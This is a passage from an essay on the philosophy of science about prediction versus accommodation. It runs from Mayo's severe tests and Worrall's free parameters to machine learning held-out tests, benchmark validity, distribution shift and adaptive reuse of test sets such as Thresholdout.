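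*Fitting your theory to the facts* (Howson 1990) gives a simpler counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. An urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket many times, putting it back each time, then claims that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion among the draws.

Suppose 620 of 1,000 draws are black. The usual margin of error is then about three percentage points, so we claim that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. The claim comes entirely from the draws, and the draws are also very good evidence for it. If the true proportion were just under 59%, 620 or more black draws would turn up only about one time in forty. If it were 50%, they would turn up less than one time in a trillion, so we don't need a second thousand draws to believe that most of the tickets are black.

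The urn example works because we already know how the draws behave. Each draw has the same chance of being black, and no draw affects another, so we only have to estimate that chance from the data. If the black tickets lay on top and nobody mixed the tickets, the same calculation could be badly wrong.

Mayo traces Giere's mistake to an ambiguity in the phrase "no matter what". When a scientist builds a hypothesis to fit her data, the hypothesis will fit no matter what the data are. It does not follow that it would fit no matter whether it is true. A hypothesis built this way always passes the test of fitting the data, but this does no harm if false hypotheses rarely pass.

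### Severe tests

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, defines severity this way: a claim passes a severe test if the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. When someone has fitted the claim to the data, we have to ask how often that method of fitting produces false claims.

The simplest example is a class average. A teacher averages her students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and gets 1121. The claim that the class average is 1121 comes from the scores, so the scores could not have refuted it. Yet the test is as severe as possible, because correct arithmetic cannot produce a false average. New data would add nothing. But the claim is only about these students, and the same scores would be a much weaker test of the claim that next year's class will also average 1121.

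Measurement works similarly. In a case that Hitchcock and Sober raised against Mayo, Marsha measures her desk with a tape and reports that it is 150 centimetres long, give or take one. Her claim may seem to have run no risk, because she would have reported whatever length she read off the tape. Mayo replies that if the desk had been 200 centimetres long, Marsha would probably have reported 200, which is what we want from a measurement.

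A claim can also be use-novel without facing a real test. Mayo describes a polling method that estimates that at least half the population approves of the president, whatever the sample shows. The pollster does not use the sample to build his claim. But the poll does not support the claim, because he would have announced the same thing if only a third of the population approved.

Mayo also uses severity to settle a disagreement about Fresnel. Giere says that Fresnel used the known bands in building his theory, while Worrall says he did not. Mayo thinks the prize committee was impressed instead by how closely Fresnel's formula matched the 125 measurements of the bands that he compared it with. The formula was off by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre in 115 of them, and the largest error was five hundredths. Such close agreement would have been very improbable if the formula had been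 badly wrong, however Fresnel arrived at it.

Even the eclipse test that Popper admired depended on claims fitted to the data. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe off West Africa. Newton's law implied that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.87 seconds of arc, half of Einstein's figure, assuming that gravity pulls on light as it does on matter. To measure the bending, the astronomers had to compare each eclipse photograph with one of the same stars at night, and correct for differences in scale and alignment between the two plates. They estimated both the corrections and the bending from the same photographs.

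The estimate from Sobral was 1.98 seconds, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 0.18, and the estimate from Príncipe was 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. If the Newtonian figure of 0.87 had been right, a result as high as Sobral's would have been practically impossible, and one as high as Príncipe's would have had about a 5% chance. So the claim that light bends by more than 0.87 seconds passed a severe test at Sobral and a fairly severe one at Príncipe, even though the astronomers had fitted both estimates to the photographs.

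The eclipse did not test the whole of general relativity as severely. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, points out that the theory could have been false in many ways that the photographs did not test. An impressive prediction may therefore support one part of a theory strongly and the rest much less.

### Hunting for correlations

In the late 1940s, researchers looked for links between how parents had trained their babies and the children's later personalities. Freudian theories of the time held that certain kinds of training, such as gradual weaning, were good for children. The researchers reported, for example, that more of the gradually weaned children had "high social standards" and that late bladder training was associated with little nail-biting.

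Mayo (1996), in *Hunting and Snooping*, takes this case from the statistician Leslie Kish. The researchers had run 460 significance tests with a threshold of 5%, which means that a test of two unrelated things will still show a link 5% of the time. Eighteen tests showed a link, eleven of them in the direction that the popular theories led people to expect.

The eleven confirmed expectations are less impressive given how many other tests were run. If none of the 460 links had been real, we would still expect about 23 to appear by chance, which is more than the researchers found. The claims they picked out fitted the data, just as the class average fitted the scores. But their procedure would almost certainly have produced some links to report even if infant training had no effect on personality, so those claims were hardly tested.

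Rescuing a claim after each failure has a similar effect. Mayo's example is a psychic who says he can see a drawing inside a sealed envelope. When he fails, he adds that his power does not work while sceptical scientists are watching. The amended claim fits the failure, but if he would add an exception like this after any failure, his claim would survive whether or not he had the power.

### Worrall on adjustable numbers

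In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall separates support for a general theory from support for a specific version of it. On his view, when scientists use data to set a free parameter (an adjustable number in the theory), the data support the version with that value over versions with other values. But the data give us reason to believe that version only if we already have independent reason to believe the general theory.

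The wave theory of light provides an example. When light of one colour passes through two narrow slits, it produces evenly spaced bright bands on a screen. According to the theory, the spacing is approximately

λL / d,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L is the distance to the screen and d is the distance between the slits. The theory does not say what wavelength the yellow light of a sodium lamp has. If the slits are half a millimetre apart, the screen is one metre away and the bands are 1.18 millimetres apart, the wavelength must be about 590 billionths of a metre.

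The spacing is excellent evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave. It gives little support to the wave theory itself, because the theory could have accommodated a spacing of 1 or 2 millimetres just as easily. Once the wavelength is set, however, nothing in the theory is left to adjust, and it implies that slits a quarter of a millimetre apart will give a spacing of 2.36 millimetres. A measurement that agrees supports the wave theory, even if somebody made it years ago.

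Mayo mentions that Worrall applies the same idea to Newtonian explanations of Mercury's orbit. A defender of Newton could suppose there is unseen matter near the Sun and choose the amount that produces the missing 43 arcseconds. From Mercury's orbit we can then calculate how much matter there must be if Newton's law is right and such matter exists. But the orbit gives us little reason to believe the matter exists, and astronomers who looked for it did not find it. General relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without a quantity that has to be chosen to fit them.

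Worrall's distinction makes Giere and Howson easier to reconcile. In the urn example, we already have good reason to trust the core theory that the draws are random and independent, so the draws strongly support the estimated proportion. Giere's argument is more plausible when the core theory is in doubt and its defenders can adjust it to fit almost any result. However, Hudson (2007), in *What's really at issue with novel predictions?*, finds both Worrall's and Maher's defences of predictivism inadequate and prefers a version in which history matters.

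### The likelihood ratio of a whole procedure

In most of these cases, we should calculate the likelihood ratio for the whole procedure, which is the chance that it would yield such a result if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it would if the claim is false. The procedure includes everything people did to get the result, such as choosing the data, trying out analyses and changing the claim.

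Suppose true claims pass a certain test 80% of the time and false claims pass it 5% of the time. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16. If researchers instead test the same claim twenty times, independently, and report only the best result, a false claim passes at least once about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a true claim almost always does. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1/0.64, or 1.6.

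| Independent tries, best one reported | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 9.8 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 |

The reported result looks the same in every row. Someone who started with even odds would reach a probability of 94% after a pass on a single try, but only about 61% if they learned that the pass was the best of twenty tries.

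Real tries are seldom independent. If researchers run twenty nearly identical analyses on the same data, a false claim that fails one will usually fail the others, and the ratio stays closer to 16. Researchers can also make up for extra tries by setting a stricter threshold for each one. With a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, a false claim would pass at least one of twenty tries only about 5% of the time. If a true claim could still pass 30% of individual tries, it would almost certainly pass at least one of the twenty, and the ratio would be about 20. So trying many times need not be a problem if whoever evaluates the result knows how many tries there were. Preregistration helps by fixing that number in advance.

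The infant-training study differs from this example because each of its 460 tests concerned a different link. Suppose again that a real link has an 80% chance of passing its test and a coincidental one has a 5% chance. For someone who can read the full list of results, a pass by any one link still has a ratio of 16, whatever happened in the other tests. But if only one in a hundred links on the list is real, the odds on that link rise only from 1:99 to 16:99, as they did for the physicist's colleague. On this analysis, the hunters' main problem is that their claims had little support to begin with, which is the problem Keynes identified.

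Mayo rejects this analysis and blames the testing process, not anyone's prior probabilities. In an example with twenty possible effects of breast-feeding, Mayo assigns the one significant link a severity of only about 36%, because a search through twenty would turn up at least one such link 64% of the time by chance. Both approaches lead us to distrust a typical correlation found by searching. The two approaches differ when the link already had strong independent support. A Bayesian could then believe it with some confidence and give the passed test full weight. Mayo would accept that there may be other grounds for believing it but deny that this test had added much.

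A high likelihood ratio does not by itself make a claim probable. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, adapts an example of Howson's in which every student who is ready for college passes a test, and so do 5% of those who are not. Mary comes from a group in which only one student in a thousand is ready, and she passes. A pass is 20 times as likely if she is ready as if she is not, but it raises the odds that she is ready only from 1:999 to 20:999, which leaves a 98% probability that she is not. Howson took the pass to indicate that Mary is not ready. Mayo objected that he would have reached the same verdict if she had failed, so the test gave her no chance to show that she was ready. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the pass supports her being ready, not how probable it is that she is, so the pass can be good evidence that she is ready even though she probably is not.

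### Can we trust the data more when the hypothesis came second?

So far I have assumed that the data are genuine. Dellsén drops that assumption and argues that scientists have less motive to doctor data when they can still adjust the hypothesis. He cites a 2009 analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

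Dellsén's historical example is Gregor Mendel, whose laws of inheritance implied that yellow peas would outnumber green ones by three to one in the second generation. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of Mendel's data to match what Mendel expected, and suspected an assistant. Dellsén argues that nobody would have suspected this if Mendel had collected the counts before he thought of the laws. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Mayo quotes, makes a similar point about the 1919 eclipse, when the astronomers knew Einstein's prediction even though he did not know what they would find.

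To work out how much this matters, Dellsén uses a formula for uncertain data that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. If D says that the reported data are accurate, the probability of a hypothesis H after the report is

P(H if D) × P(D) + P(H if not D) × P(not D).

Suppose hypothesis H has a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they are not. If we are 98% confident in accommodated data and 96% confident in predicted data, H has a probability of 79% with the accommodated data and 78% with the predicted data. The advantage of accommodation is the difference in our confidence in the data (0.02) multiplied by the difference that accurate data make to the probability of H (0.5). This advantage is small unless fraud is common in the field or the data matter a great deal to the hypothesis.

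Dellsén's argument also assumes that the scientist had no hypothesis to protect when the data came in. This is often only partly true, because someone who adjusts the details of a theory may have believed its core for years and so have a motive to make the data fit that core.

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, asks more generally whether novel prediction fixes the faults of accommodation, such as overfitting, hunting and fudging. He agrees that these faults are real but argues that prediction has problems of its own. He thinks that once we account for both, the difference between prediction and accommodation either disappears or has a more basic explanation. Where prediction keeps an advantage, he thinks it is modest and that more accommodated evidence can often outweigh it. He adds that many scientists compete over long periods to make successful predictions,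 so some theories will succeed without being true, just as someone in a large enough crowd will call twenty coin tosses correctly.

Syrjänen's case against giving predictions extra weight as a general rule seems sound, but prediction is still useful in practice to outsiders who cannot see how many analyses or adjustments went into a good fit. If researchers fix a claim and then check it once against new data, outsiders know there was only one try.

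### Mendeleev's medal and tuned climate models

Scientists do not seem to follow a consistent rule. Dellsén notes that the historian Stephen Brush studied many episodes and often found no preference for predictions over explanations of known facts. Brush found such a preference only in the case of Mendeleev's periodic table, and Eric Scerri and Worrall dispute that finding. The Davy Medal that Maher cites is weak evidence of a preference, because the Royal Society gave it jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had published a similar table without comparable predictions.

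Climate scientists face this question whenever they tune a model. A climate model calculates how air, water and heat move, but it divides the atmosphere into blocks too large to show individual clouds. Modellers therefore describe clouds with simplified formulas, and choose some of the numbers in them so that the model agrees with past observations. The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that modellers can properly use the same observations both to set these numbers and to support the model. Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 that successful predictions still support a climate model more than agreement with the observations used to tune it.

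Dellsén thinks tuning is a legitimate source of support, and adds that even committed sceptics cannot reasonably dismiss the older data as made up to fit the models. The second claim seems hasty, because scientists expected warming long before they built today's models, and a sceptic could accuse them of adjusting temperature records to match that expectation.

Worrall's distinction is more useful here. The temperature record can show that one setting of the cloud numbers is better than another, if we already have good reason to trust the rest of the model. How strongly the record supports the model's physics depends on whether modellers could have tuned a model with the wrong physics to match it just as well.

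## Is a correct answer on a held-out test a prediction?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the held-out test as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Under the right conditions, the test gives a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose an examiner wants to know what share of a large pool of chemistry questions a finished model would answer correctly. She draws n questions from the pool at random and marks the model's answers. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits how far her score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

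√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If the model scores 90%, the examiner can say its accuracy on the pool is between 85.7% and 94.3%, using a method that is wrong at most 5% of the time. The margin would be 13.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 10,000. These margins are conservative because they must hold whatever the model's accuracy. For accuracy near 90%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.9 points with 1,000 questions.

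The formula does not depend on the model's size or how it works, so the examiner does not have to count adjustable numbers as she would for the Akaike score. She does need three conditions to hold, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists. The questions must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

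Questions used to train a model aren't independent of it, so they break the bound's condition. A program that stores 1,000 four-option questions with their answers and guesses on everything else would score 100% on the stored questions but about 25% on the rest of the pool, an error of about 75 points. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) makes the same point about bounds of this type in general. Leaked questions can cause the same failure. Repeated use of one test can too, because this form of the bound covers only a single model that nobody changes or selects based on its scores.

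The draws may also not be independent, which is easy to overlook. In the cancer experiment by Pizzochero and Ratti, each held-out set contained between 4,264 and 14,670 patches of tissue, all from two slides. Patches from one slide share a stain and a patient. As a test of how the model will do on new slides, each set is therefore closer to a sample of two than of thousands.

### Unseen tissue from the same hospital

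A correct answer on a held-out test seems to be a prediction on the usual account of use-novelty, because nobody used the test items to build the model. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that such an answer is usually an accommodation.

One argument starts from White's comparison of choosing a theory to taking one off a library shelf. The design of a neural network fixes a huge set of possible parameter settings, and training selects one of them. On this view, a correct output y for an input x is an accommodation if training selected the model to give y for x, and a prediction if it did not.

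A narrow reading of this definition would make every correct answer on an unseen patch a prediction. But Pizzochero and Ratti think training selects a model for patterns, not individual inputs. They take their notion of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every element. For example, sending a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if we send each dot separately, but far fewer if the dots form five evenly spaced bars and we send only the size and number of the bars.

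Their cancer model is a small image-recognition network. They trained it five times, from different random starting points, on tissue from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They measured its performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC averaged 0.98 on unseen slides from Radboud and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another Dutch hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

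Patches from Radboud have some patterns that come from cancer and others that come from how Radboud prepares slides. Training selected the model on both kinds, and an unseen Radboud patch has both, so Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that a correct answer on it is pure accommodation. A patch from Canisius shares the cancer patterns but has its own staining patterns, so a correct answer on it is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would need an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and the model could get that right only by luck.

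This argument may seem to imply that the bending of starlight was not a prediction either, since it shares a pattern with older evidence. Gravity was already at work in the planetary orbits that Einstein knew about. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that Einstein also relied on principles about gravity and motion that did not come from the data, whereas the other constraints on training a network are not specific to its subject matter.

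That is a real difference between Einstein and a neural network, but the criterion excludes useful evidence. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Penny predicted a second batch of data from the same source as her first. The criterion would count her success as an accommodation, even though it was evidence that she had not overfitted. Developers use held-out tests mainly to learn whether a model has overfitted.

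### Measuring the distance from the training data

Pizzochero and Ratti also try to measure how far each answer leans towards prediction. Inside the network, each patch becomes a list of 512 numbers, called its representation, and patches that the network treats alike have similar lists. They rescale every list to length one and write z(x) for the list that belongs to a new patch x. Its prediction score is

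S = (1/√2) × (1/k) × Σ ‖z(x) − z(xⱼ)‖,

where the sum runs over the k training patches whose lists are closest to z(x). In words, S is the average distance to the k nearest training patches, divided by √2. That is the largest distance possible, because none of the numbers is negative. A score of 0 means that the network represents the patch exactly as it represents some training patches. A score of 1 means that the patch's list is at right angles to all of theirs.

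With k = 10, correct answers on the Canisius patches had a median score of 0.11, or an angle of roughly 9 degrees out of a possible 90. Nine in ten scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Wrong answers had a median of 0.19. Even among correct answers, the model tended to be less confident when the score was higher (rank correlation −0.85). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs are mainly accommodations, and that models are most likely to fail where a success would count as a prediction.

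The score may not quite measure what they want, because it compares patches as the trained network represents them. A network that has learned to ignore staining will place a Canisius patch close to Radboud patches with similar tissue. The patch then gets a low score because the network generalises well, even if the images look very different. The median scores for the two hospitals were almost the same, although by their argument only the Radboud answers are pure accommodations. With k = 1, the median was 0.10 at both hospitals, and with k = 1,000 it was 0.18 at Radboud and 0.19 at Canisius.

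The link between high scores and errors also comes partly from how the training data is distributed. The training patches form two dense bands, one for cancerous tissue and one for healthy tissue. A patch that falls between them is far from the training data and hard to classify, whichever hospital it comes from.

To show that the result also holds for a larger network, Pizzochero and Ratti repeated the measurement on ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter model from Meta trained on data from 2021 or earlier. It fills in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model fills in missing words. Pizzochero and Ratti hid 15% of the amino acids in each of 300 proteins that entered a curated database in 2026, and had the model fill the gaps. The 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17 with k = 10, and the highest was 0.43. These scores come from comparing the proteins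 with a sample of 10,000 older ones. Using the full training set could only have lowered them.

These proteins were newer than ESM-2's training data, but most new entries in such databases are relatives of old ones. The experiment illustrates how similar new data can be to old data. It is less informative about individual answers, because the score averages over a whole protein. Every gap in a protein gets the same score, whether it was easy or hard to fill.

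### Single answers and overall accuracy

The examiner who reports an accuracy of 90% is making a claim about a whole pool of questions, based on all 1,000 marked answers. It doesn't matter to her whether any one answer is an accommodation in Pizzochero and Ratti's sense. She takes her estimate from the sample, as in Howson's urn example, so her claim is also a well-supported accommodation.

She needs questions the developers have not used, because otherwise the marks would not behave like random draws. But she would gain nothing by announcing the 90% in advance.

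In the working paper *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, Huegerich (2025) disagrees more directly with Pizzochero and Ratti and counts success on held-out data as prediction. Huegerich assesses the method that turns known data into a forecast, as well as the curve or model it produces. If ten points lie exactly on a straight line, the method of fitting the best line to any two or more of them would have given the others correctly. A wavy curve through all ten points fits them just as well, but nobody could plausibly have chosen it without seeing all ten.

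In another of Huegerich's examples, a student weighs a dumbbell eight times on a balance that reads up to ten pounds in steps of a tenth, and gets 3.0 pounds each time. For every curve that fits these eight readings and a held-out ninth, about 99 fit the eight but miss the ninth. Mill thought that a mistaken interpretation of an inscription would very likely fit its hidden letters too, but here nearly all the mistaken curves fail, so fitting even one held-out reading is strong evidence for a curve.

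Pizzochero and Ratti ask what training selected the finished model to do, while Huegerich asks whether the method could have reached the answer without seeing it. Pizzochero and Ratti can therefore use the word "prediction" differently from Huegerich when describing the same test. The examiner's estimate and its margin of error are the same either way.

### From a score to an ability

Pizzochero and Ratti's argument matters more when somebody takes a high score to mean that a model recognises cancer or understands chemistry. One model might recognise the shapes of cancer cells, while another might rely on a shade of purple that goes with cancer only under one hospital's staining method. Both would do well on unseen slides from that hospital, so a high score there has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two explanations. Adding more slides from the same hospital would shrink the score's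 margin of error but leave the ratio at about 1.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use construct validity to analyse the gap between scores and broader conclusions. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers ask what justifies drawing conclusions about intelligence from, say, answers on an IQ test. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of validity for benchmarks, each of which supports a different conclusion.

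| Kind of validity | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The model would score about the same on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, come at random from one population, and are numerous enough |
| External | The model would score about the same on other relevant tests | Its performance holds up across related data, problems and scoring rules |
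| Content | The model is this good at the task in general | The test problem matches the task, the items represent its range, and the scoring rule rewards doing it well |
| Consequential | The model would be this useful in a particular application | The scoring rule reflects the costs of mistakes, and the test resembles the application |
| Auxiliary | No model could do much better | Researchers tried varied enough models and measured all the relevant facts |

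One of their examples is ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs on which the reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57% between 2010 and 2015. But 120 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and about a fifth of the photographs have more than one plausible label. A model also gets five guesses per photograph and is marked correct if any of them matches the label. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is marked correct. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street.

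When researchers collected new photographs by the method used for ImageNet, the models did 11–14% worse but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which models classify images better, but not about how often a model would be right on images in general.

A good score can also be a poor guide to usefulness. GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, beat an established physics-based system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. But it does not provide uncertainty estimates, which energy companies need when they plan backup supplies.

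Interpreting a low score also requires additional assumptions. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for American 15-year-olds from a long-running survey of their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best score for grades was 0.19. This may reflect limits in the data rather than people's lives being inherently hard to predict. The survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and it still left out relevant facts. Researchers who later interviewed some of the families found a girl whose grades were better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family.

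Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest two further checks for claims about the abilities of language models. Scores on a test of some ability should correlate with scores for related abilities, but not with scores for unrelated ones. If a model's chemistry score rose by ten points only because it had learned to mark its answers in the right format, the test would be measuring something besides chemistry.

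### Testing in another hospital

Testing a model on data from a different source can separate explanations that an ordinary held-out test supports equally. A model that relies on one hospital's shade of purple should do badly at a hospital where the stain is different, while a model that recognises cancer cells should still do well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model that recognises cancer cells would pass a test at another hospital 75% of the time, and one that relies on the stain would pass 15% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model recognises cancer cells, rather than relying on the stain, by five.

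Pizzochero and Ratti similarly think that success under distribution shift can strongly confirm that a model has captured the patterns that matter, although they still class most of the correct answers as accommodations. They are more doubtful about a popular argument for this view, which is that a model's success would be a miracle if it had not captured something real about its subject. They object that an accommodated success is no miracle, because training explains it. But training on Radboud slides explains success at Canisius only if the model learned something the two hospitals share, rather than relying on Radboud's stain.

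Other experiments with the same collection of tissue images show how much accuracy can change between hospitals. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) reported that accuracy fell from 93.2% on unseen tissue from the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many different models on the collection. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%.

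The drop in Pizzochero and Ratti's experiment, from 0.98 to 0.94, looks much smaller, perhaps partly because they measured it with the AUC. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patches, so it can stay high even when the model's cut-off between cancerous and healthy tissue is wrong for the new hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti also randomly varied the brightness and colour of the training images, which should make a network less dependent on the exact stain. Miller and colleagues found that strong random changes to the training images made results at the new hospital much less variable, though differences remained.

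The tissue images are unusual in this respect. Across more than 3,000 models and several other image tasks, Miller and colleagues mostly found that accuracy on a new source was very closely related to accuracy on the original one, although it was often lower. For one pair of photograph collections, a straight line through the rescaled accuracies accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. In such cases, an ordinary held-out score is a good guide to which models will do best on the new source. But someone has to test models on the new source to find out whether the relation holds for a given task.

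It can be hard to tell why a model does worse on a new source. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If the wheat grows more densely in the new fields, its heads are harder to pick out, and even a model trained on those fields would make more mistakes. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model, where possible, with one trained with data from the new source. In records of police stops in New York, models did worse for some racial groups and locations, but training models specifically on those groups or locations did not reduce the gap. Koh and colleagues attribute the gap to noisier data.

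Even success on a new source may not carry over to others. Radboud and Canisius are both Dutch hospitals and used the same two dyes, so success at both is weak evidence that the model would work on tissue prepared with other dyes. A test at a third hospital would add most if that hospital differed from the first two in a way that could plausibly mislead the model.

### New molecules in familiar places

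Drug research provides more recent evidence about how new a test item has to be. AlphaFold3 and similar models calculate how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits inside a protein. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 2,600 cases that became public after the models' training data ended in September 2021. The models did better the more closely a case matched a training example in its molecule, the molecule's position and the protein pocket around it. A later model, Boltz-2, had nearly two more years of training data, which gave it more close matches but did not seem to help it with unfamiliar cases.

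Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. AlphaFold3 placed about 70% of 489 new molecules correctly in a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Its accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely the molecules resembled those in its training data.

The two results may be compatible. Up to 326 structures of the same viral protein with other molecules were public before the models' training data ended, and many of the new molecules attached to it in the same few ways. Kim and colleagues compared the molecules' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues also considered their positions in the pocket. A chemically new molecule can still take a position similar to one in the training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) reported a similar pattern for the related task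 of estimating how strongly molecules bind. The correlation between one model's estimates and measured strengths rose from about 0.1 to about 0.5 as the model's training data covered the protein's family better, while the similarity of the molecules made no significant difference.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether AlphaFold3 captured how the protein changes shape around a molecule. It missed all 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had swung open, and found only four of the 19 in which part of the backbone had twisted. The crystals used in the experiments may have caused some of these shapes, but Kim and colleagues take the failures as further evidence that such models learn particular patterns of contact more than the underlying physics. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) similarly found that one model predicted structures accurately but was wrong in nearly every case about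 how common the different arrangements are.

If the 489 molecules were a random sample of those that chemists might try in this protein, Hoeffding's formula would put AlphaFold3's success rate within about six points of 70%. Someone who claims that AlphaFold3 has learned the physics of binding should also expect it to predict how the protein changes shape, but it mostly got those changes wrong.

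## What does a held-out score show after the test has been used many times?

In 1986 the American defence research agency DARPA began funding a speech recognition programme. Its manager, Charles Wayne, graded the researchers on shared recordings. At first they objected to being tested twice a year, but soon they were testing themselves every hour, according to a recollection by Kenneth Ward Church in *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Church called this hill climbing. A researcher changes the system, tests it, keeps the change if the score rises, and tries another.

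Hill climbing can fit a system to a test even if no test item enters the training data. Some changes raise the score because they improve speech recognition in general, and others because they happen to suit the test recordings, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

### Many models fixed in advance

Suppose an examiner marks k chemistry models on the same n questions, and all the models were finished before anyone saw a score. The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by ε or more cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most k times Hoeffding's limit for one model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is therefore within

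√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of the model's true accuracy. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million. It covers all the models at once, including whichever comes top. Because k is inside a logarithm, marking more models costs the examiner little. She could bring the margin for a thousand models back down to 4.3 points by using about 2,900 questions.

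### Four hundred random answer sheets

This bound fails if people use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet gets about 5,000 answers right, typically give or take 50. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the contestant reverses every answer on it, so that a sheet with 4,960 right answers becomes one with 5,040. For each question, the contestant then takes the majority answer among the 400 sheets and submits the result. With k sheets and n questions, its expected score is about

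0.5 + √(k/n)/π,

as long as k is much smaller than n. Here that is 56.4%.

After the reversals, the average sheet has 50.4% of its answers right. This means that, on average, about 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right on any one question, with a typical variation of 10. That is only 1.6 sheets more than half, but the excess favours the right answer on every question, so the majority answer is right 56.4% of the time. The contestant still knows nothing about the subject and would get about 50% on new questions.

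Picking the best of the 400 random sheets would have given only about 51.5%. If the contestant had fixed all 401 sheets in advance, the margin of error would have been 2.2 points, and it would have taken at least about 10³³ sheets to widen it to 6.4 points, the error actually seen. But the last sheet depended on 400 decisions about whether to reverse a sheet, so it could have been any of 2⁴⁰⁰ sheets. Counting all of those widens the margin to 11.9 points, which covers the error. In the worst case, the error from adaptive reuse grows roughly with √(k/n), while the error for models fixed in advance grows only with √(ln k/n). With as many random sheets as questions, the majority vote would score about 79%.

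Developers try hundreds of changes, keep those that raise the score and combine them. Unlike random answers, some of these changes are real improvements.

### The reusable holdout

The simplest protection is to keep a second test that nobody sees until the end. Netflix did this in its competition to predict how subscribers would rate films. The competition ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions. As *Datasets* recounts, the company kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner. The second half is fully protected only until its scores are released.

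*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a way to use one test repeatedly. An algorithm called Thresholdout holds the test items and answers developers' questions about their models. It works as follows:

1. A developer submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
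3. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted. The algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with a little random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so developers cannot work out exactly how large a difference was.

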